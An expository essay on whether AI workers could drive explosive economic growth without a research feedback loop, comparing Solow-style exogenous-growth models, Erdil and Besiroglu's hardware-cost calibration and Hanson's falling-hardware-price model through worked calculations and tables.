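# Can AI cause explosive economic growth without increasing returns? Exogenous-growth models and the price of hardware

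## What the question asks, and the growth theory behind it

Explosive economic growth is growth of world output of about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times today's rate. The term comes up mostly in work on artificial intelligence, because all modern economies are limited by the inability to build more workers, and AI that could do people's work would remove that limit. Most models in which AI leads to explosive growth also rely on a feedback loop through research. More output funds more researchers, human or artificial, and their discoveries raise output further. An exogenous-growth model leaves out this loop. Technology stays constant or changes at a rate set outside the model, and the economy grows by building more of what people already know how to build. The question is whether growth could reach 30% a year in such a model.

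There is strong evidence that ideas get harder to find, meaning that each further 1% of productivity takes more research than the last. Someone who expects that trend to persist may reasonably doubt that the research loop can ever run fast. But if machines that build machines are enough by themselves to cause explosive growth, it could happen even without a fast research loop. Whether it did would then depend on quantities such as the price of hardware, how quickly it wears out and how much of its output a society invests.

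### Thirty percent a year

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defines explosive growth as growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu 2023) uses the same number but requires world output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count.

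For comparison, ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund puts world growth at 3.5% for 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026. At 3.1% a year, world output doubles in about 23 years and is 36% larger after a decade. At 30%, it doubles in under three years and is nearly fourteen times as large after a decade. Even China, which has had the fastest sustained growth of any large economy, averaged only about 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, and it was catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere.

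Growth rates from here on are continuous unless otherwise noted. At a continuous rate of g, output multiplies by e^g over a year, so a continuous rate of 0.30 is annual growth of 35%, and annual growth of 30% is a continuous rate of 0.26. At today's growth rates the difference is too small to matter.

The definition depends only on how fast the economy grows, not on whether growth is accelerating. An economy that grew by 35% every year for three decades would qualify. Growth can also accelerate for a very long time without being explosive. In the historical series that Davidson uses, world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Explosive growth and acceleration are easy to confuse because the research loop tends to produce both. Without the loop, fast growth need not accelerate, so steady growth at a very high rate becomes the natural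 thing to look for.

### Why more machines are not enough today

The standard account of growth through investment goes back to 1956, when the economist Robert Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, set out a model with two inputs. Capital, K, is the stock of machines, buildings and equipment. Labour, L, is the number of workers. A production function is a rule that gives output, Y, for any amounts of the inputs, and the most common one is the Cobb-Douglas function:

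Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

A is total factor productivity, the multiplier that stands for technology. If A doubles, the same machines and workers produce twice as much. The exponent α is the weight of capital, which economists usually put between 0.3 and 0.4. With α = 0.3, a 1% rise in capital adds about 0.3% to output.

Capital changes for two reasons. People save a share s of output and invest it, and each year a share δ of the existing stock wears out or becomes obsolete, which is depreciation. So the stock grows by sY − δK a year. (Solow himself measures output after replacing worn-out capital, which hides δ but changes nothing important.)

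If the workforce and technology stay fixed while people keep investing, doubling the stock of machines raises output by only 23%, since 2^0.3 is 1.23, and multiplying it by ten only about doubles output. But wear rises in proportion to the stock, so eventually all investment goes to replacing what wears out, and growth stops. In Davidson's example, handing out more laptops helps people get more done at first, but eventually nobody is left to use the next one.

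Saving more does not change this. If an economy at its resting point permanently doubles its saving rate, capital grows for some decades and then settles at 2.7 times its old level, with output about 35% higher (2 to the power 0.3/0.7). Growth then returns to zero. Lasting growth in output per worker has to come from A. If A rises at a rate g, output per worker ends up growing at g/(1−α), a little faster than technology because some of the extra output goes into extra machines. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a literature review by Trammell and Korinek (2023), puts labour productivity growth in rich countries since the Industrial Revolution at about 2% a year.

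### How easily machines replace people

The result depends on an assumption about how well machines can replace workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms increase their ratio of machines to workers when workers become 1% more expensive relative to machines. The Cobb-Douglas function has an elasticity of one. The scarcer input holds output back when the elasticity is below one, but not when it is above one.

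Suppose one unit of machines and one unit of labour, with equal weights, produce one unit of output. If the number of machines then rises a hundredfold while the workforce stays the same, the increase in output depends on the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour. With an elasticity of one half, output rises to 1.98, and no quantity of machines would bring it to 2. With an elasticity of one, it rises to 10. With an elasticity of two, it rises to about 30, and then grows nearly in proportion to the stock of machines. If machines and labour are perfect substitutes, it rises to 50.5.

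Trammell and Korinek report that the elasticity between capital and labour today is not above one, and a meta-analysis that Erdil and Besiroglu cite puts the plausible range for the United States at 0.45 to 0.87. So the pessimistic result for a fixed workforce describes present economies fairly well, but growth theory does not require it. In one of the worked examples in Solow's paper, the elasticity is two, and output per head can rise without limit even though technology never improves, provided the economy saves enough and is productive enough for capital to grow faster than the labour force.

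In the extreme case, AI can do everything a worker does and so substitutes perfectly for human labor. Trammell and Korinek write this case as Y = AK + BL, where A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year and B is the output of one human worker. Even with A fixed, output grows exponentially, and the human share of it shrinks towards zero.

### Letting investment build the workers

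One can describe such machines as capital that no longer needs people or, equivalently, as labour that investment can produce. The second description makes the comparison with Solow's model easier. Solow explains in a footnote that his results differ from an earlier theorem on balanced growth because in his model "capital cannot be used to produce labor." Without that restriction, the model behaves quite differently.

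An input is reproducible if investing output can increase its stock. Machines are reproducible, but human workers no longer are. Davidson argues that until about 1880 more output led to more people, because it meant more food, and that afterwards richer societies had fewer children. Erdil and Besiroglu think that not being reproducible sets labour apart from everything else the economy uses on a comparable scale, and that this is why AI could have effects that electricity and computers did not. Those technologies made workers more productive but did not let anyone manufacture more workers.

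Suppose, then, that investment goes partly into ordinary machines and partly into AI workers, in constant proportions, so that the two stocks grow together. They can count as one composite stock, K. Once AI workers far outnumber people, human labour hardly affects the total, and output is

Y = A · K^β

The exponent β measures returns to reproducible inputs, which is to say how much output rises when all of them double. Doubling K multiplies output by 2^β. Dividing investment less wear by the size of the stock gives the rate at which the stock grows:

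growth rate of K = s · A · K^(β−1) − δ

With A constant, what happens in the long run depends on the term K^(β−1).

If β is below one, that term shrinks as the stock gets larger. Each addition yields less than the one before, so growth slows. With depreciation, growth falls to zero, as in the model with human workers, although the economy may become much larger first.

If β equals one, the term is always one and K drops out of the equation. The economy then grows at sA − δ, whatever its size, for as long as the assumptions hold. This growth involves no research and does not accelerate. A larger stock produces proportionally more output, which funds proportionally more investment.

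If β is above one, growth speeds up as the stock gets larger. With β = 1.1 and no wear, each doubling of the stock takes about 7% less time than the one before. Infinitely many such doublings take a finite number of years in total, so output in the model becomes infinite on a definite date. Nobody takes the date literally. As Davidson points out, any growth model applies only within limits, and this one would fail long before output became infinite. Models with a research loop usually have β above one, because technology acts in them as one more reproducible input.

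The table compares the cases. Output growth starts at 0.30 in every row, technology is constant, and depreciation is zero to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Returns to reproducible inputs (β) | Growth rate after 10 years | Growth rate after 20 years | Output after 20 years (start = 1) | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.043 | 7 | fades towards zero |
| 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.18 | 99 | fades towards zero |
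| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 403 | stays at 0.30 |
| 1.1 | 0.41 | 0.66 | about 5,800 | infinite in year 37 |

Constant returns look like a knife-edge assumption, since any departure from β = 1 changes the long-run outcome. Davidson criticizes many growth models for yielding steady growth only if some parameter takes an exact value that nobody has a reason to expect. Over a couple of decades, though, a small departure matters much less. With β = 0.9, growth drops below 30% a year in the fifth year and so fails the definition of explosive growth. But after twenty years the economy is a hundred times its original size and still growing about six times as fast as the world economy does now.

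### Two meanings of constant returns

There is good reason to expect β to be near one. Economists ordinarily assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all physical inputs while holding technology fixed doubles output. The usual defence, called the replication argument, is that a second copy of every factory, with identical equipment and the same number of equally skilled workers, should produce as much as the original. The stock of knowledge doesn't need to double, because both factories can use the same design.

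That assumption concerns all inputs together. Returns to reproducible inputs concern only the inputs that investment can increase, which in today's economy means capital but not labour. A Cobb-Douglas economy can therefore have constant returns to scale, because its exponents sum to one, and still have sharply decreasing returns to reproducible inputs, because investment can increase only capital, whose exponent is 0.3. If AI workers can replace people, investment can increase labour too, so labour's exponent of 0.7 is added and β rises from 0.3 to 1 without any change in the production function.

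Even then, β reaches one only if no fixed factor (an input that investment cannot increase) matters to production. Solow stated that constant returns to capital and labour presuppose "no scarce nonaugmentable resource like land." Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in output below 5%. If that share were the exponent on land in a Cobb-Douglas function, β would be about 0.95, and doubling everything else would raise output by 93%. But the Cobb-Douglas form is fairly favourable to growth because it lets other inputs substitute for land indefinitely. If the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else is below one, land's share of income rises as the economy expands, and its fixed supply eventually stops growth. A small share today is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that land won't limit growth.

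If technology, A, improves at a constant rate g for reasons unrelated to the economy's own research, growth with β below one settles at g/(1−β) instead of fading to zero. That is about 1.4 times the rate of technical progress in Solow's economy, where β = 0.3, and 20 times that rate when β = 0.95. When β equals one, the growth rate keeps rising because sA − δ rises with A. Output is still finite at every date, so growth can accelerate without limit and still not produce the infinities in the last row of the table.

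Constant returns keep growth steady but don't by themselves make it explosive, and the steady rate may well be low. With a saving rate of 20% and depreciation of 5% a year, growth of 30% a year requires A = 1.75, so each dollar of the composite stock must produce $1.75 of output a year. On Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the American economy in 2019 produced about $20 trillion a year with a capital stock of $70 trillion, or 29 cents per dollar of capital. Without better technology, output per dollar can rise sixfold only if AI workers are so cheap to build, compared with the factories and offices they work with, that a dollar spent on them adds far more output than a dollar of capital does now.

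## The case that constant returns and present hardware prices are enough

The idea that machines could sustain growth without better technology is much older than any attempt to price an AI worker. In Solow's example with an elasticity of two, the production function is

Y = a²·K + L + 2a·√(K·L)

where a measures how productive machines are. Machines can produce something even with no workers at all, and as they pile up, the first term comes to dominate. The capital stock then grows at close to s·a² a year, and output per head keeps rising as long as this outpaces the labour force.

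Solow also considers whether people might stop saving once machines are so plentiful that they earn very little. There is little reason to worry about that in this example, because one more machine always adds at least a² to output, however many there are already.

Prettner (2017), in *A Note on the Implications of Automation for Economic Growth*, later made the substitution explicit by adding a second kind of capital to a standard model of capital accumulation. Ordinary machines help workers, while automation capital replaces them. In this model, growth can continue forever with constant technology, and it is fastest at one split of investment between the two kinds of capital.

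Heer and Irmen (2019), in *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Labor Share*, found a flaw in how Prettner splits capital between robots and equipment. Both are ways of storing wealth, so in equilibrium they must earn the same return, but the model does not ensure that they do. Heer and Irmen think this invalidates Prettner's main findings. Growth without technical progress is still possible, however. Trammell and Korinek assume that investors allocate capital efficiently between robots and equipment, which equalizes the returns, and output still ends up growing in proportion to the capital stock.

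None of this establishes how fast the economy would grow. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest case, Y = AK + BL, it grows rapidly unless people save a negligible share of output or A is very low. So we need to know whether A is very low, and we can't work that out from theory.

### A workforce that investment can build

Erdil and Besiroglu get a number by putting a price on the AI worker. They start from a Cobb-Douglas function:

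Y = A · L^α · K^(1−α)

L is the number of workers, human and artificial, and K is ordinary capital such as buildings, vehicles and machine tools. α is now the exponent on labour, so it is about 0.7, whereas in the earlier account of Solow's model it was the exponent on capital and was 0.3.

People invest a share s of output. A fraction f of that investment buys AI workers at c dollars each, and the rest buys ordinary capital. The two stocks therefore change each year by

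change in L = s·f·Y/c − δ_L·L

change in K = s·(1−f)·Y − δ_K·K

where δ_L and δ_K are the two depreciation rates. Technology is constant and no fixed factor appears, so returns to reproducible inputs are constant and long-run growth is steady.

To find the rate, ignore depreciation for the moment. If both stocks grow at the same pace, the ratio between them must equal the ratio between the yearly additions to them, which is L/K = f/((1−f)·c). Putting this ratio into the equation for K gives

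growth rate = s · A · f^α · (1−f)^(1−α) · c^(−α)

The growth rate depends on f because AI workers and ordinary capital need each other. With f close to zero the economy has few workers to use its equipment, and with f close to one the workers have nothing to work with. The expression is largest when f equals α, so about 70% of investment should go to AI workers. The best steady rate is then

growth rate = s · A · α^α · (1−α)^(1−α) · c^(−α) − depreciation

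where depreciation is an average of the two rates, weighted by α and 1−α.

At that split, another dollar spent on AI workers adds as much output as another dollar spent on ordinary capital. Investors seeking the best return would reach it without a planner, so Heer and Irmen's objection to Prettner does not apply here. The split also makes the term that multiplies s in the formula equal to the yearly return on a dollar of investment, so the growth rate is the saving rate times that return, minus depreciation.

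Cheaper AI workers raise growth, but less than proportionally, because they still need ordinary capital, whose price has not changed. Halving c multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.7, or about 1.6.

### Fitting the model to the American economy

The remaining unknown is A. Erdil and Besiroglu choose it so that the production function reproduces the United States in 2019, with output of $20 trillion a year, capital of $70 trillion and 180 million workers. With α = 0.7 this gives A of about 2,337. The number means nothing by itself, since it depends on measuring output in dollars and labour in people. (Elsewhere in the paper they list a workforce of 165 million. Using that instead would make the final threshold about 9% more generous.)

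With this value, and with depreciation small enough to ignore, the formula becomes

growth rate ≈ 1,260 · s · c^(−0.7)

Setting the growth rate to 0.30 and solving for c gives the explosion threshold:

c ≤ $150,000 · s^(10/7)

Erdil and Besiroglu put c at $15,000, based on an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs and the price of chips when they were writing. This excludes the cost of a robot body. Growth of 30% a year then requires a saving rate of about 20%, which they consider ordinary for Western countries and low for East Asian ones. On these figures, a society with a fairly normal saving rate would have explosive growth once AI could do the work, even if technology and hardware improved no further.

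The result is quite sensitive to the price, c. At $5,000 per AI worker, a saving rate of 9% would be enough. At $50,000 it would have to be 46%, and at $150,000 people would have to invest everything they produced. A tenfold error in c would not be large for a quantity of this kind, but it could determine whether the required saving rate is easy or impossible to reach.

A is also calibrated to the American economy, while explosive growth is defined in terms of world output. Most of the world produces much less with its workers and equipment, so applying the result to the world assumes that AI workers could reach American productivity wherever people put them. That seems reasonable for work that AI can do remotely, but is less obvious for work that depends on local roads, power supplies and courts.

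### Undercutting wages is a much weaker condition

One might think that once an AI worker is cheaper than a human one, the rest follows. To test this, one needs the adoption threshold, the cost below which building an AI worker pays better than other investment. Trammell and Korinek derive it for a model nearly identical to this one. In the notation used here, investors start to build AI workers once

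c < (K/L) · α/(1−α)

In a competitive economy, one more worker adds output equal to the wage. On the American figures above, labour's 70% share of output is about $78,000 per worker per year. Another dollar of ordinary capital adds about 8.6 cents a year. An AI worker is therefore a better investment than ordinary capital if it costs less than about $900,000, the price at which $78,000 a year is an 8.6% return.

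Neither paper compares the two thresholds, but we can compare them by putting Erdil and Besiroglu's data into Trammell and Korinek's condition. If we ignore depreciation, AI workers become worth building when they cost about $900,000 each, but the cost must fall by a further factor of 60, to about $15,000, before they cause steady explosive growth with a 20% saving rate.

Depreciation lowers both thresholds. If AI workers lose 30% of their value a year and other capital loses 5%, an AI worker has to earn back that 30% plus the 3.6% that ordinary capital earns after depreciation. The adoption threshold then falls to about $230,000 and the explosion threshold to about $7,000, so the gap is still more than thirtyfold.

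The gap is this large because the two thresholds require very different returns. For adoption, AI workers only have to match what capital earns today, 8.6% a year before depreciation. Growth of 30% with a saving rate of 20% requires a return of 150% a year, which is 17.5 times as much. Since the return is proportional to cost raised to the power −0.7, the cost has to fall by a factor of 17.5^(10/7), or about 60.

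If an AI worker cost $400,000, firms would build AI workers rather than ordinary equipment. Human wages would stop rising as capital accumulated, since anyone who wanted more labour could buy it at a fixed price. The share of income paid as human wages would shrink towards zero. Yet the economy would settle at growth of about 3% a year, roughly what the world has now. At $100,000 per AI worker, it would settle at 8%, very fast by historical standards but far from explosive. So AI that undercuts human wages need not cause explosive growth, even if it can do every job.

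Growth would settle at these rates, but it could be faster in the first years. At today's wages, a $15,000 AI worker would earn back its price in about ten weeks, so all investment would at first go into AI workers. If manufacturers could meet the demand at a constant price, a fifth of American output would buy 267 million AI workers a year, more than the present workforce. Output would initially grow at about 100% a year. After five and a half years, it would be about 18 times its original level, and growth would have slowed to the steady 30%.

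In the same calculation, with 20% saving, growth starts above 30% for any cost below about $52,000, but it stays there only if the cost is below $15,000. At $30,000, explosive growth would last a little over three years and multiply output by about 3.6, after which growth would drift down towards 19%. This initial burst depends on factories supplying AI workers in enormous numbers from the first day, and any delay would reduce it much more than it would lower the steady rate.

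Trammell and Korinek also argue that adoption doesn't have to wait for cheaper machines. In a normally growing economy, technology raises wages year after year, so if the cost of a robot stays constant, even an expensive one will eventually be worth building. They conclude that rapid growth and a collapsing labour share will probably arrive at some point, whatever happens to the price of machines.

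This seems right, but the formula above suggests the wait after adoption could be long. Better technology raises both thresholds at the same pace, about 2% a year if output per worker was growing that fast. An economy that crossed the adoption threshold only because wages had risen would still have a factor of 60 to cover, which would take about two centuries at 2% a year.

### How little equipment the AI workers have

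A return of 150% a year, far above anything in the present economy, is possible because AI workers and their equipment cost so little relative to what they produce. In the calibration, the average American worker uses $389,000 of capital and produces $111,000 a year. In the economy that grows at 30%, an AI worker costs $15,000, uses about $6,400 of ordinary capital and produces about $32,000 a year. That is less than a third of what a worker produces now, but about one and a half times the $21,400 combined cost of the AI worker and its equipment.

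The explosive economy thus has a vast number of thinly equipped workers. Each has a sixtieth of the equipment that an American worker has today, yet the Cobb-Douglas function implies that output per worker would fall only to 29% of its present level. That is probably plausible for some work. An AI that writes software needs no desk, office or parking space, and could perhaps manage with less than a sixtieth of the equipment its human predecessor used. But a lorry driver, whether human or robot, needs a whole lorry to deliver anything.

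How far output falls depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which the Cobb-Douglas form fixes at one. Erdil and Besiroglu do not apply the measured American range of 0.45 to 0.87 to this calculation. The table varies the elasticity while keeping their American data, labour's 70% share and a saving rate of 20%, again without depreciation.

| Cost of an AI worker | Steady growth, elasticity 1 | Steady growth, elasticity 0.7 | Steady growth, elasticity 0.5 |
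|---|---|---|---|
| $900,000 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $400,000 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| $100,000 | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| $15,000 | 30% | 17% | 11% |
| $5,000 | 65% | 25% | 14% |
| $1,000 | 200% | 39% | 16% |

The elasticity hardly matters near the adoption threshold, because workers there have about as much equipment as they do now. It matters much more when an AI worker costs $15,000, where elasticities from 0.45 to 0.87 give growth of between 10% and 24% a year. All of these rates are below the explosive level of 30%. With an elasticity of 0.7, reaching that level would take either a saving rate of about 36% or an AI worker that costs less than $3,000.

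When the elasticity is below about 0.58, no hardware price is low enough to cause explosive growth at 20% saving. Ordinary capital becomes the scarce input, and even unlimited free labour can raise output per unit of that capital only up to a limit. With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, a dollar of ordinary capital yields at most about 95 cents of output a year, so growth cannot exceed 19%.

Unlike a shortage of land, this problem lowers the steady growth rate but never makes growth fade. Ordinary capital is reproducible, so returns to reproducible inputs are still constant.

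It is hard to say how much weight these lower figures deserve, because economists estimate the elasticity from an economy in which equipment per worker changes gradually, and a sixtyfold reduction is far outside that experience. Engineers could eventually redesign equipment for a world in which labour is nearly free, for instance by running every machine around the clock, which would raise the long-run elasticity above the measured one. But the Cobb-Douglas form is an equally long extrapolation, and a favourable one. The $15,000 threshold therefore looks more like the optimistic end of a range than its middle, although growth of 10% to 24% a year would still be three to eight times today's rate.

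### More workers or more consumption

Erdil and Besiroglu themselves raise an objection about what the extra output is for. If the world's population doubled, and the new people were just like the existing ones, world output might well double too once there had been time to build houses and factories for them. But nobody would be richer, because income per person would be unchanged. Economists call this growth along the extensive margin (more people) rather than the intensive margin (more per person).

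AI workers, like the new people, add to the workforce. But if world output excludes what AI systems consume, their production must either raise the existing population's consumption or go into further investment. Giving the same people ten times as much may be harder than providing the usual amount to ten times as many people. Someone with enough food, clothing and furniture wants better things rather than ten times as much of each, and better things may need new technology, which the model rules out.

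Erdil and Besiroglu partly agree. They expect explosive growth to be significantly harder if AI cannot speed up research, but they argue that consumption per person can still rise a long way with what people already know how to make. Incomes differ enormously across the world and within rich countries. In most countries, raising everyone to the standard of living of the wealthiest residents would increase output by orders of magnitude without new inventions, because the wealthy already live that way. They add that resource shortages would be no more of an obstacle to this than to supporting a larger population.

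The reply succeeds against the strongest version of the objection, that growth could not be explosive at all without new technology. Explosive growth could clearly last for several years, and how many depends on how far up the existing range of incomes people can go. At a continuous rate of 30% a year, output rises tenfold in under eight years, a hundredfold in about fifteen and a thousandfold in twenty-three. So if the wealthiest live a hundred times better than the average, copying their way of life would support about fifteen years of explosive growth. That would transform the world, but it is much less than the indefinite growth in the model.

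The last part of the reply, about resources, is less convincing. Some of what rich people buy, such as a house in the best part of town or a ticket to the final, is valuable because few can have it. If the population doubles and builds a second set of cities, there are twice as many houses in the best parts of town, whereas people who get richer in the same cities bid up the price of the existing ones. For these goods, the intensive margin is harder than the extensive one, and spending on them probably rises as people get richer.

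Trammell and Korinek describe a model in which consumption lags in this way. Machines can build more machines without human help, but consumption goods require both machines and people, combined in a Cobb-Douglas function. If capital has a weight of 0.3 in that function and the stock of machines grows by 30% a year, consumption grows by only 9%. With an elasticity of substitution below one, consumption would depend on technology that makes human workers more productive, and the growing stock of machines would add little to it. Trammell and Korinek set the case aside because it relies on the exact Cobb-Douglas form. It also departs from the premise that AI can do all the work. Still, it shows that the stock of machines can grow explosively without comparable growth in consumption.

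Output includes investment as well as consumption, so it could still grow explosively for a time as machines built more machines. But people invest in order to consume later, or for purposes such as military strength, and a society with little use for more goods would have little reason to keep investing a fifth of its income in making them. The objection seems to limit how long explosive growth could last without new products more than whether it could begin.

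### How far the authors stand behind the number

Erdil and Besiroglu write that they "do not strongly endorse" the calculation's conclusions because it makes many simplifications. They treat it as evidence that explosive growth is "not unlikely" even without research by AI. Overall, they think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work. That estimate also relies on the research loop, which they consider a relatively strong argument, so it doesn't measure their confidence in this model alone.

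Some of the simplifications favour fast growth. The model leaves out robot bodies and lets people buy any number of AI workers at the same price. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the paper by the research organisation where both authors worked, warns that a surge in demand for computing hardware could drive up its price. In the first year, buyers would need enough hardware for 267 million AI workers.

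Other simplifications make growth in the model slower than it might be. In the model, an AI worker is never better than the average American employee, but in practice people could run as many copies of the best available system as their hardware allowed. Software might also improve until it needed less computation than a brain to do the same work. And the model holds the price of computing power constant, although that price has been falling for decades.

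## The case that falling hardware prices do the work, even with decreasing returns

Erdil and Besiroglu hold the price of an AI worker constant and ask whether it is low enough for explosive growth. In an older model by the economist Robin Hanson, growth depends instead on how fast the price falls. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (first circulated in 1998 and usually cited in its 2001 version), Hanson found that growth could settle at 45% a year even with clearly decreasing returns to reproducible inputs.

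Hanson starts from a Cobb-Douglas function with three inputs:

Y = A · L^α · K^κ · M^γ

L is labour, the number of human workers plus the number of AI workers, so the two are perfect substitutes. K is ordinary capital, which here includes people's education and training. M is the stock of ordinary computers, which help workers but do not replace them. (Hanson uses different letters for some of these.)

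The three exponents add up to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output. Hanson assumes this partly to keep growth from accelerating without limit and partly to be conservative, since many growth models have constant or increasing returns.

People can consume output, turn it into ordinary capital, or spend it on computers and AI workers at a price of c per unit of hardware. General technology, A, improves at a constant rate, and c falls at a constant rate. Both trends come from outside the model. Nothing wears out, and new capital is ready for use immediately.

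### Why a falling price makes buyers wait

Suppose investors require a return of r a year. A factory whose price stays the same only has to produce r per dollar invested. Hardware has to produce more, because its owner also loses money as the price of new hardware falls. If the price falls at a rate d, the condition for buying is

yearly product of one unit of hardware = (r + d) · c

Someone who waits a year before buying earns interest of r·c on the money and then pays about d·c less for the same machine. To be worth buying now, the machine has to produce at least the sum of these, about (r + d)·c, during the year.

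With prices halving every two years, d is 0.35. At a required return of 10%, an AI worker that costs $15,000 must produce only $1,500 a year if its price is constant, but about $6,700 a year if its price is falling this fast. The falling price is a loss to the owner, but unlike wear, it does not shrink the economy's stock of machines, because the hardware still works as well as it did when new.

The same condition lowers the adoption threshold. On the American figures used earlier, an AI worker with a constant price is worth building at about $900,000. If its price halves every two years, investors should wait until it costs about $180,000. Rapid progress in hardware makes investors wait for a lower price, but it also brings the price down to that level much sooner.

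### Growth before and after machines take over labour

The steady growth rate follows from how fast each input grows. Output grows at rate g, general technology at rate a and the human population at rate n.

Ordinary capital has to keep earning r. Its yearly product per dollar is κY/K, which stays constant only if K grows at the same rate as output, g. The yearly product of a computer is γY/M, and this has to fall along with the price of hardware, at the rate d. So the stock of computers grows at g + d. While AI workers are too expensive to build, labour grows at n. Adding up the contributions gives

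g = a + α·n + κ·g + γ·(g + d)

and solving for g gives growth before machines take over labour:

g = (a + α·n + γ·d) / (1 − κ − γ)

Once AI workers are worth building, investors buy them on the same terms as computers, so labour also grows at g + d. The population term disappears, and labour's exponent joins that of computers:

g = (a + (α + γ)·d) / (1 − α − κ − γ)

Hanson sets the exponents at 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for ordinary capital and 0.02 for computers. He assumes that general technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5% a year, and hardware prices halve every two years. With these values, world output grows by 4.3% a year before the change and 45% after it, so its doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months.

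When machines take over labour, growth rises about tenfold, for two reasons. First, labour becomes reproducible, which raises the returns to reproducible inputs from 0.52 to 0.77. Any given rate of technical progress then produces about twice as much growth, 4.3 times that rate instead of 2.1 times. Second, the exponent on hardware rises from 0.02 to 0.27, so the fall in hardware prices has the same effect as general technical progress of more than 9% a year, compared with 0.7% before.

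In the model, falling hardware prices offset decreasing returns. Doubling the inputs less than doubles output, but as the inputs get cheaper, investors can afford to add them faster. The earlier rule for steady growth with decreasing returns and improving technology still holds if the falling price of hardware counts as technical progress.

In Hanson's model, the long-run growth rate does not depend on the saving rate or the price of an AI worker. The price determines only when investors start to build AI workers. After that, growth approaches 45% as long as prices keep halving at the assumed pace. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, by contrast, the price sets the growth rate.

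As in Solow's model, the saving rate affects the size of the economy but not its long-run growth rate. It does affect how long the economy takes to reach that rate. Suppose people keep investing 20% of output. When AI workers first become worth building, hardware equivalent to the whole human workforce costs about half a year's output. Spending all investment on this hardware would add 37% to the labour force in the first year, which raises output by 9% at an exponent of 0.25. General technology adds another 1%, so growth starts at about 10%.

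A rough simulation from that starting point suggests that growth would take more than twenty years to pass 30%. Hardware prices would have to keep halving throughout, falling to less than a thousandth of their initial level. People might save much more when returns are so high. With the preferences Hanson uses as an example, they would be investing around 70% of output by the time the economy was growing at 45%. But at today's saving rates, 45% growth would be decades away.

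Hanson expected readers to find such growth hard to believe, and pointed to a separate projection from historical growth rates. Its median prediction was that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. World output still takes more than twenty years to double. The projection had wide error bars, so the delay does not refute it, but it now gives the model little independent support.

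### What happens if prices stop falling

The price trend comes from outside the model, so we can remove it. If hardware prices do not fall (d = 0), growth after machines take over labour is 0.01/0.23, or 4.3% a year. Hanson does not report this case, so we calculated the figure from his model.

That is the same as growth before the change, to the nearest tenth of a point. So if hardware prices stopped falling at the moment AI replaced the whole workforce, long-run growth would not rise. There might be a burst of investment first, because buyers would no longer gain by waiting, but it would fade. If prices had never been falling, growth would go from 2.9% to 4.3%, so making labour reproducible helps a little by itself. The whole jump from 4.3% to 45% depends on prices continuing to fall.

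The table extends the same arithmetic to slower declines, keeping Hanson's other numbers.

| Time for hardware prices to halve | Fall in price each year | Steady growth before | Steady growth after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 29% | 4.3% | 45% |
| 3 years | 21% | 3.8% | 31% |
| 5 years | 13% | 3.4% | 21% |
| 10 years | 7% | 3.2% | 12% |
| never | 0% | 2.9% | 4.3% |

A growth rate of 0.30 requires prices to halve about every 3.2 years, a fall of nearly 20% a year. Hanson assumed a faster decline, so the model can still produce this growth rate if prices fall somewhat more slowly than he assumed. But the decline has to last as long as the explosive growth does. A single large drop in hardware prices raises the level of output but has no lasting effect on the steady growth rate.

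Fast growth still depends on falling hardware prices when the exponents are closer to one. Hanson also raises all three by 20%, while lowering the rate of general technical progress so that growth before the change stays the same. Returns to reproducible inputs are then 0.92, and output doubles in less than six months. But if prices stop falling, growth in this version is also below 5%.

The calculation also treats the whole AI worker as hardware, with a price that falls as fast as that of computer chips. In a more detailed version of the model, Hanson separates hardware from software and lets only hardware get rapidly cheaper. He finds that the results carry over, but the price trend gets less weight. Suppose hardware prices halve every two years, and half of machine labour's exponent belongs to software, robot bodies and other things whose prices stay constant. Growth then settles at 26%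 a year in continuous terms, or about 30% counted annually. So at that rate of price decline, chips must make up roughly half of an AI worker, or more, to bring the economy to the edge of explosive growth.

### Ever more workers with ever less equipment

In the steady state of Hanson's main example, output grows at 45% a year and the number of AI workers at 80%. Ordinary capital grows only as fast as output, so ordinary capital per worker and output per worker both halve every two years. After twenty years, each worker has about a thousandth of the ordinary capital that workers had at the start.

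A sixtyfold reduction already made a large difference when capital and labour were poor substitutes, and here it never stops. The problem does not appear in the Cobb-Douglas form, because there each doubling of the workforce raises output by the same percentage.

If we keep returns to reproducible inputs at 0.77 but set the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below one, AI workers eventually become so plentiful that adding more contributes almost nothing. Growth is then limited by ordinary capital, whose price is not falling. Even though hardware keeps getting cheaper, growth gradually falls to 0.01/0.23, the same 4.3% as with constant hardware prices. How long this takes depends on the elasticity, and fast growth could last for many years first. Still, this seems to me a more serious weakness than decreasing returns, since falling hardware prices can compensate for those.

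The falling price also lowers wages. A human worker competes with an AI worker whose yearly product has to equal (r + d)·c. When c halves every two years, so does the wage, and Hanson notes that it could fall below what a person needs to live on. People could still become much richer if they kept a constant share of the capital, because income from capital would grow with the economy. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, wages stop rising but don't fall, because the price of an AI worker is constant.

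### When machines take jobs gradually or leave some to people

Machines may never take every job, even if they could. For example, Hanson notes that some customers attach status to being served by a real person. If such jobs keep an exponent of 0.05, instead of zero as in the main example, world output doubles every 27 months rather than every 18. That is growth of about 31% a year, which is barely enough to count as explosive. Wages then rise with world output, because people spend a constant share of it on human services.

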